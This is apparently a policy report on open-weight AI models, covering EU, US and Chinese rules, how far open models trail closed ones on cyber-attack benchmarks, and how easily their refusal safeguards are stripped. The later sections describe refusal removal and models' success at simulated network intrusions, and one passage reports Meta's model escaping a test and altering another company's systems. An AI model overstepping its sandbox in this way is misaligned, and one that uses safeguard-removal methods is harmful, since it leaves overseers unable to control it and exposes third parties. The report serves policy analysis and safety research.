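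Measure 4.2 in that chapter comes closer than any other rule to forbidding the release of dangerous open weights. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it commits signatories to release a model only if they deem its systemic risks acceptable. But each signatory decides for itself what is acceptable, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Non-signatories must still meet the Act's duties, but they can choose another way to show that they do.

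Some of these rules fit open weights awkwardly. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks requires companies to secure unreleased weights but exempts any model weaker than an open-weight model already on the market. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it also means that each strong open release reduces the number of closed models a company has to guard.

Models stripped of their refusals are a bigger gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model may take on a provider's duties, particularly if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes far less, so a person who posts a stripped copy would not normally have these duties, even though that copy may be the one attackers use.

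Since August, the AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It seems to be starting gently. The Commission confirmed in late August that it had requested information from more than 30 providers, and the first request focused on systemic risk, according to Zhang (2026), *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*. It did not publish the full list. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that technical talks with companies have been the AI Office's main tool and will continue. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

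The timing of the Act's duties is a particular weakness for open weights. Zhang argues that these duties depend on a provider placing a model on the market, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research. Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the AI Office without delay, which may give it some warning, but they don't need its approval to release them. If the Office later found a published model unsafe, the most it could do about the model itself would be to have the files removed from European platforms.

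### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts the computing used for later retraining. The invented model above would fall well short even with the extra text. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new model, it also has to publish a report summarising its risk assessments. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have to publish a shorter report. Penalties go up to $1 million (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

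The law has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so offering weights for public download counts as deployment. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers can discount information that is publicly available in similar form, unless it comes from a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer because a rival's open-weight model already gives it.

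The reporting duties suit closed models better. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. A company that runs its own service can look for such incidents, but one that has published weights will know about misuse of private copies only if someone tells it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have limited their ability to publish weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to SB 53, and the final law omits the ban. It requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million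 for later ones.

Neither law sets a level of danger at which a developer must keep a model's weights private. A company with a lax framework could comply by describing it honestly and following it. Zhang notes that Illinois's AI safety law goes slightly further by naming development as well as deployment, but its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

### The voluntary federal review

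President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 covers only the dangers from models' cyber abilities. It directs officials to build a classified test of these abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

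The order explicitly bars its use to create a mandatory licence, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A developer can decline the review, and the order does not stop it from releasing a model that did badly. The administration told companies in August that it would not safety-test open-weight models, so those models do not get even this light review.

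The review of closed models may be less voluntary than the term suggests. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that companies cooperate under the threat of export controls. The government had already shown in June that it was willing to use them.

### Anthropic's withdrawal and Kimi K3's release

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The legal theory was unusual because foreign users were only sending requests to a service and receiving answers, and nobody was sending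 the models themselves abroad. The government relented, and the models returned on 1 July.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights on 27 July (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). During those 11 days, Moonshot or the Chinese government could still have kept the weights private. After the upload, no US or Chinese government order could have done to K3 what the Commerce Department did to Mythos 5.

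US export law also offered no obvious way to stop the release. Cheung and Wang point out that a January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but left published weights alone. The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling model weights. That may be slightly too strong, since the government can pressure American companies that host a model, but it's true of the files themselves.

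The two cases show that the government's power over a model depends on how its developer releases it. The government can cut a company off from its customers overnight only if the company still controls the model. The cases do not prove that the government restrained the more dangerous model, though it had more reason to act on Mythos 5, which was stronger at hacking than K3.

This may also affect what customers choose. Zhang (2026) writes in *欧盟的“有条件需要”* that European companies took the June withdrawal as a warning that a foreign supplier could cut them off. French President Emmanuel Macron raised the same worry at that month's G7 summit. A model that runs on a company's own hardware avoids the problem. Zhang also cites companies that cut their costs by more than 90% by switching to DeepSeek, so it is hard to say how much the withdrawal itself affected customers' choices.

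### Whether the review should include open weights

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that a company's decision to publish weights should not excuse it from safety testing. He gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a badly configured test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. A company can't take back published weights, so if open-weight models stay outside the review, the government would examine only the kind of release that a company can reverse.

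Government reviews of open-weight models can be useful even if users can remove the safeguards. Testers could measure what a model can do without its refusals, which is what officials need to know before the weights are released. MacCarthy instead defends testing the safeguards by pointing out that fine-tuning can also remove them from closed models. That is true, but it is a weaker argument because access controls still apply to a closed model.

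MacCarthy accepts that a mandatory review would need a ban on models that fail it. Critics say this would stop only law-abiding companies, since others could download the files abroad. He compares this objection to the claim that gun control disarms only the law-abiding, and says most people get large models through platforms within reach of US law, such as Hugging Face or the big cloud companies. Enforcement through these platforms would probably deter casual users, but it would do much less against a state agency or a criminal group with its own computers. MacCarthy grants that foreign developers and data centres are the real difficulty. He would make compliance a condition of access to the US market and seek China's cooperation.

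Opponents worry that restrictions would weaken American developers. According to Lawfare, more than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad limits on open models. An article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. This is a good argument against a ban, but a 30-day test is not a ban, and MacCarthy opposes banning open models in general. The objection would be stronger if the review applied only to American models, because Chinese developers could then publish first.

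Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) suggests focusing on the companies that provide access to models, which are often best placed to deal with misuse. It also calls for abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims. Rules for inference providers could cover much everyday use, including use of models published long ago. But they would not cover private copies, so they would complement a pre-release review rather than replace it.

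### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author once led AI diplomacy at the State Department, proposes starting with prompt, public testing of Chinese models. The article estimates that CAISI could do this regularly for about $60 million a year. The tests would lead to standards, voluntary at first, which government contracts could later make binding. The Commerce Department could then use its powers over foreign technology to stop American companies from hosting models that don't meet the standards. It used those powers in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

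The plan aims mostly to protect American users from hidden security flaws and Chinese government propaganda in the models they run, rather than to prevent misuse. An American cloud company's refusal to host K3 would hardly deter an attacker who wants it for its hacking ability, as long as the files remained available elsewhere.

The US government had done little of this by the autumn. It had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for allegedly copying American models, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, and was relying on narrower measures such as bans on government purchases. (Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons.)

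A rule of 16 November applies before a model is released, to the chips that developers use for training. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users, and chip sales to countries such as Malaysia and Thailand face extra licensing requirements (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). A White House official had said that Moonshot used advanced chips through clusters in Thailand. The rule might therefore slow Moonshot's next Kimi model, but it does not affect the Kimi models already published or require any developer to add safeguards.

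### China's rules and its promised law

China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does. A company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. According to China Policy, 748 generative AI services had filed by the end of 2025. These rules apply to Moonshot's chatbot in China, but they do not require approval to publish model weights.

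Chinese regulators once came close to requiring companies to build their services only on registered base models. A document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, included this requirement, which would have given developers a reason to register a model before others used it in China. Geopolitechs reports that a later draft of the national standard dropped it after industry objected. The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is still written for services.

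TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) addresses open models directly, warning that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models for opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit. The framework would match precautions to a system's risk, judged by factors such as where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. That principle does not list openness as a factor. Mills describes the framework as extending oversight to open-source models, but its stated purpose is to build consensus, so it is better understood as guidance.

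China's most direct move towards controlling weights is a draft catalogue of export rules, published on 16 October, that adds 23 AI technologies. It would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American approach in June was nearly the reverse, treating access to a hosted model as an export.

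China's draft export controls would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported. Read broadly, the draft could apply to a model like GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download. Restricted technologies could still leave China if the exporter follows the rules, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter summed up the draft as "not the end of open weight". The controls are also meant to stop core technology from leaking abroad, so a developer could satisfy them by publishing a model only inside China, without making the model any safer.

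Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules closer to safety regulation. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier scheme from Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers of basic models would file with regulators, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models relevant to national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would bar developers from publishing weights that people could use to learn how to make biological or chemical weapons. Neither proposal is law, though the Commerce Ministry has talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on the most advanced models.

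On 3 November China's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that developers and operators are to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, with transition periods and regulatory sandboxes to ease the burden. The official who announced the plans also said China would keep encouraging open development. It is not yet clear whether the law will require models to pass a test before developers release their weights.

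The Chinese government could act without waiting for that law. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials can already stop any Chinese company from releasing weights, so they must have judged the risks of K3 and similar models acceptable. They might change their minds after a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model can help create a pathogen. Even then, they might ask for better filtering of training data instead of a ban. Some developers have acted before the government. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax has held back certain capabilities from the public version of its new M4 model.

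Courts could also influence developers by making them pay for harm. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court applies a fault-based standard to generative AI software, so a victim has to show that the provider was at fault as well as that harm occurred. Without an agreed list of precautions for open weights, it would be hard to say what a careful developer should have done.

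### Whether any regime sets a minimum

Suppose a large developer publishes a model that is very good at hacking. The developer has tested the model and disclosed the results, but the only safeguard is refusal training. In California, this would be legal if the developer's own framework allowed it. The federal government would not review the model. In China, the developer would need to file only if it also ran a public service, at least until the export catalogue is final.

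The EU is the exception because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce the risk as well as assess it. The AI Office could argue that refusals are not enough if users can remove them. But the Act doesn't list the safeguards a downloadable model must have, and the Code lets signatories choose among several. A developer might not learn that its choice was inadequate until after the weights were public.

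No regime yet sets common minimum safeguards for open weights. The EU has a general duty that enforcement might develop into such a minimum, and the American states require little more than honest assessment and reporting. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would have federal agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The agencies would have six months to publish them. For open weights, they would first have to decide which safeguards still count once anyone can alter the model.

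## How soon do downloadable models match closed ones?

Without common minimum safeguards, a company that guards a dangerous closed model keeps that model's abilities out of general reach only until someone else publishes the weights of an equally capable one. The capability lag is the time from the closed model's release to the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. Testers have measured this lag most carefully for hacking, where most estimates from the second half of 2026 are between four and seven months.

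### Working out the lag

A tester gives an open-weight model and a series of closed ones the same tasks, finds the earliest closed model that did about as well, and subtracts the dates:

capability lag = open-weight model's release date − matching closed model's release date

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, with earlier closed models from Anthropic. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, a lag of 4.3 months. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, a lag of 6.7 months.

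A lag in months doesn't measure the gap in ability. If closed models barely improved for six months, an open-weight model six months behind would be almost as good as the best. But AISI counts two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 came out that June but matched models from before the jump, so it was further behind in ability than "four months" suggests.

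### AISI's July study

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the open-weight models it thought most likely to lead on hacking. It gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software and breaking weak cryptography, and allowed five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, and eight usually need an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

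AISI also ran both models on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 on average and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but slightly understates the lag for V4-Pro.

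The longer lag on the range may be because models lack the skill for a particular step or because they lose track during a long task. AISI says its results can't separate the two. In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark leans towards a more general weakness, suggesting that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. AISI gives the range less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges to draw on.

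For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in tests it did not publish at the time. A separate American test supports this. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored below Claude Opus 4, a model five and a half months older, on both of CAISI's hacking benchmarks. So the lag seems to have shortened in 2026, but the old and new ranges overlap, and the new one is based on only two models.

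AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. An attacker who tuned a model for hacking might get better results.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. These are AISI's figures, at the developers' advertised prices.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
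| One short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| One full-length run on the range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| One full-length run on the range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |

Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs help when success is partly luck, but not when the model gets stuck at the same step every time. The short-task prices cover only tasks that both models solved on every attempt, which were presumably the easier ones.

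### Kimi K3 had a short lag but a wide gap

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, well past GLM-5.2's 11 but far short of the best American models' 28.5 (CAISI, 2026).

K3 also finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. No model had finished it before that spring, when Mythos Preview did so three times in ten and GPT-5.5 twice, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). K3's first known complete attack came only about three months after the first by a closed model. But one success is weak evidence that K3 was as good as Mythos Preview, and by then the most reliable closed models were finishing six or seven attempts in ten.

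The gap was clearer on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model earns credit for each stage of building an attack, starting with making the software crash. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 reached this stage on none of the flaws, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20.

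Partial credit makes K3 look less far behind. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 had an overall score of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The count of complete exploits is probably a better measure for judging misuse, since an attacker has much less use for an exploit that only crashes a browser.

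The testers had switched off the outer filters on the American models to see the most those models could do. The results therefore compare the models' capabilities, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

K3 was weak on ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, scored far higher about a month later. The lag behind closed models depends on the best open-weight model available, so one strong release can shorten it suddenly.

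### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the frontier of June

By December, AISI had built harder ranges and used them to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, which AISI took to represent the closed frontier in June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three networks.

- Doing Life is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and weak login methods turned off. The model starts inside and has to complete 23 steps.
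- Doing Life Advanced starts the model outside the network with no password, and its only way in is a website left vulnerable on purpose. The machines inside have up-to-date software.
- Zero Energy has no planted route at all, and a security review found no known way to break in.

| Range | Complete attacks by Kimi K3.1 Pro | Complete attacks by Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
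| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Average progress on Doing Life was also close, with Kimi reaching step 20 and Mythos 5 reaching step 19. On the advanced version, Mythos 5 came within two steps of finishing.

AISI says the two models performed "comparably", and the data are too limited for a more precise comparison. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so either model could be much better than the other. AISI says it can't rule out modest differences.

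Besides having no human defenders, the ranges were easier than a well-run company's network in other ways. The models faced no penalty for setting off alerts, and AISI had built an attack route into both Doing Life networks. None of the ranges included cloud services, which many real companies rely on. The results are good evidence that K3.1 Pro can attack a small, lightly defended network by itself once it has a way in, but weak evidence about whether it could do the same to a bank with a security team.

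AISI did not test exploit development this time, which was K3's weakest area. Constantin reported that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights. So a broader set of tests might have put K3.1 Pro further behind Mythos 5.

AISI had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards for these tests, whereas K3.1 Pro refused nothing as Moonshot offered it.

Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Martin. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on Doing Life, where three attempts in ten worked, and about $420 on the advanced version. Failures may well cost more, since a stuck model can keep going until it runs out of budget. Even so, these sums would not deter many criminals. Writing new exploits costs more but is still cheap for what it produces. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues,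 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, nearly five months after Mythos 5. Both figures fall within the July range, and AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Open-weight models have still become more capable. In June the best one got only about a third of the way through The Last Ones. By November anyone could download one that sometimes completes an attack on a better-protected network.

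Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of December 2026 during 2027. Those closed models include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models, which solved Zero Energy, a simulated network in which experts had found no known weakness, in every run they completed. If the forecast is right, an open-weight model will be able to break into such a network by the end of 2027.

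### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that downloadable models trail closed ones at hacking by six to seven months. The estimate comes from a short analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). At first this lag looks longer than AISI's estimate.

Most of the difference comes from the end date used to measure the lag. Epoch combines many hacking tests into one index, on which GLM-5.3 scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Epoch measured the lag from those releases to mid-October, although GLM-5.3's weights had been public since 28 August. Measuring to 28 August gives a lag of 5.8 months behind GPT-5.4 and 4.2 months behind GPT-5.5, close to AISI's figures.

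*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both counts for general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available closed model, 64 days after Fable 5.1's release. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

The count to the release of the weights measures how much time defenders had before a capability became public. The count to the present day shows how out of date the best open-weight model is, and it rises every day until somebody publishes a better one.

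By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 1 December. A rule that bound only American developers would not have changed the overall lag, because K3.1 Pro had already set it.

Estimates of the gap also depend heavily on what the tests measure. Several groups have tested GLM-5.2, for example. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it 3.4 months behind closed models on Artificial Analysis' general index. CAISI ran its own tests and matched the model overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but matched it to Opus 4.6 on hacking.

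| Tests given to GLM-5.2 | Closed model it equalled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's tests overall | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| AISI's cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

Easy tests can hide how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones. On one set of school math competition problems, the downloadable GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and the closed Mythos Preview 99.5%, too close to show much difference between them. On a private CAISI test of translating programs from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

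Developers can also tune a model for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open-weight models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. Z.ai placed its coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that the model could not have seen in training. Clark suspected something similar of Kimi K3.

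Estimates of how far downloadable models lag closed ones in general ability have not fallen as the estimates for hacking have. Epoch put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a slightly longer lag for the first months of 2026.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why hacking might lag behind other skills. Some developers may train their models partly on the answers of stronger closed models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a rival collecting Claude's answers would find few examples of such help. If this is right, access controls on a closed model restrict its own users and also slow the progress of the open-weight models that follow.

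That would be an important benefit, but there is little evidence for it. It fits Kimi K3, which did well on general tests and badly on exploits, but not GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall on CAISI's tests. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, which suggests a simpler explanation, that models gain the skills their developers work on.

All of these figures depend on which closed models the testers include. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Counting unreleased models would make the lag longer. But outside defenders can't use a closed model until the company gives them access, so their head start begins only then.

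### Biology

None of these estimates covers biology separately, although defence may be slowest there. AISI says its hacking results can't be extended to other fields.

The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This estimate combines two subjects and is too imprecise to compare with AISI's figures. CAISI tested how often and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions. It exceeded the American models on both, but CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct.

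General science scores are a poor measure of how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones. On a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the downloadable GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, which taken literally would imply no lag. Most strong models now do about that well, so the scores do little to distinguish them. The questions also test knowledge and reasoning, not the ability to help someone through months of laboratory work.

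OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss give a rough minimum for how far one open-weight model lagged behind closed ones. The closed model o3 was 111 days older and still did better, so gpt-oss was more than three and a half months behind. Another developer's open-weight model may have been closer.

To measure the lag in biology properly, testers would need to give the same realistic tasks to a series of open and closed models with known release dates, as AISI does for hacking. Until they do, applying the four-to-seven-month figure to biological weapons is a guess.

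### Who can run a model with nearly three trillion parameters

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Maier describes K3.1 Pro as built on the same base. Memory is the main obstacle to running a private copy. K3 saves computation by using only some of its parameters for each fragment of text, but the chips normally have to hold all of them.

The memory needed depends on how precisely the computer stores each number. Lower precision saves memory but usually reduces accuracy slightly. The table's figures are arithmetic, based on 2.8 trillion parameters and Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory.

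| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights alone | Minimum number of H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 40 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 20 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 10 |

The requirement is somewhat higher because the chips must also store the text the model is processing. Servers usually have eight of these chips, so running a private copy would take at least two servers at the lowest precision and three at eight bits, which CAISI used for GLM-5.2.

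This rules out almost anyone working from home, but not a government, a company, a university or an organised criminal group, any of which could rent the chips from a cloud company instead of buying them. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each chip, three servers would cost $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day. The user would also need someone who can make several servers work together as one. A cloud company could check who was renting the chips, but it would see much less of what the customer asked the model than an inference provider would.

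Home users have to wait for smaller models to improve. Willison (2025) quoted an assessment by Artificial Analysis that, in August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most capable model that could run on a single data-centre chip, and its 20-billion-parameter version was the most capable that could run on a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from the same month that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

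The lag is therefore longer for people who can't rent a cluster. If Epoch's finding held for hacking, a person with a good gaming computer could run a model comparable to Mythos Preview by about April 2027. This date is uncertain because the finding concerns general performance and is more than a year old. The ability to carry out long attacks may also be harder to fit into a small model than the skills ordinary benchmarks measure.

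People who can accept a provider seeing their requests don't need this hardware. AISI accessed K3.1 Pro through an API. An attacker can choose between a $42 attack that a provider could log and a cluster that costs far more but keeps the requests hidden from any provider.

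## Do safeguards last once weights are public?

A person who runs a private copy of a model avoids the provider's logs, but the copy still has whatever safeguards the developer built into its weights, mainly refusal training and data filtering. Refusals have not lasted, and in a study presented in August 2026, researchers defeated them in all 21 open-weight models they tested. Filtering has held up better in experiments with small models, but there is much less evidence about large ones.

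### Why refusals come off easily

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Refusal training comes afterwards and changes the model's behavior but leaves that knowledge in place, so anyone who undoes it only has to change the behavior back.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how much capability a model's refusals can conceal. On free-response questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. An unpublished version, altered so that it no longer refused, beat the rough baseline of 20% for human experts. That version also had extra biology training and could search the web, but OpenAI attributes most of its gains in biology to the lack of refusals and the web browsing.

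Refusals can also weaken by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that further training on harmless material made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A company could weaken a model's safeguards this way when adapting it for customer service.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, reports that the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them often widens as models grow, as it did in tests of Meta's Llama 3 family. This would be expected if larger models contain more knowledge and their refusals block access to more.

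Refusals matter less for hacking, because several open-weight models rarely refuse hacking requests. The original gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's hacking tests, so an attacker who wants help with an exploit may not need a version with its refusals removed.

### Ten minutes without special hardware

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards. The newspaper removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), republished in The Irish Times. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the toxicity of ricin. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with its safeguards removed answered a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors and wrote code for stealing credit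 card details.

The newspaper used free software whose maker says people have used it to produce more than 3,500 stripped models, which have been downloaded 13 million times. The maker also claims to have stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The maker has a reason to advertise the software, and the download count includes repeat downloads by the same person. But if these figures are roughly right, people can easily get stripped models without knowing how to make them.

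The article reports that the models answered dangerous questions, but not whether experts found the answers correct or useful. It is therefore good evidence that refusals can be removed quickly, but weaker evidence of how much danger this creates.

Google replied that this kind of removal is a known problem for all open models and that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it does not release models it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. In both accounts, the refusals may not last, and safety depends on the company's judgement of the underlying model. That is reasonable as long as the company tests what a copy without refusals can do, as well as how the released version behaves.

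### What stripping does to a model's abilities

Hossain and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure this. They altered 21 models in nine ways and scored the answers from 0 to 1 on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an alteration as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For example, a model that started at 45% had to stay above about 40%.

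Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one of the alterations. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Some were not very safe to begin with, and one Mistral model started at 0.64.

Removing safeguards doesn't always leave a useful model. When the testers sought the highest harmfulness score without limiting the loss of ability, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test, where guessing would score about 10% because most questions have ten possible answers. Such a model may agree to every request but give little help. Allowing a 20% loss of ability instead of 10% also made the models more harmful by the testers' measure, so there is some trade-off between obedience and ability. But the results within the 10% limit show that a careful attacker doesn't have to give up much ability.

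The harmfulness score also has a weakness, because a specific and convincing answer can be wrong. Someone following a stripped model's instructions might not notice the error until the attempt failed.

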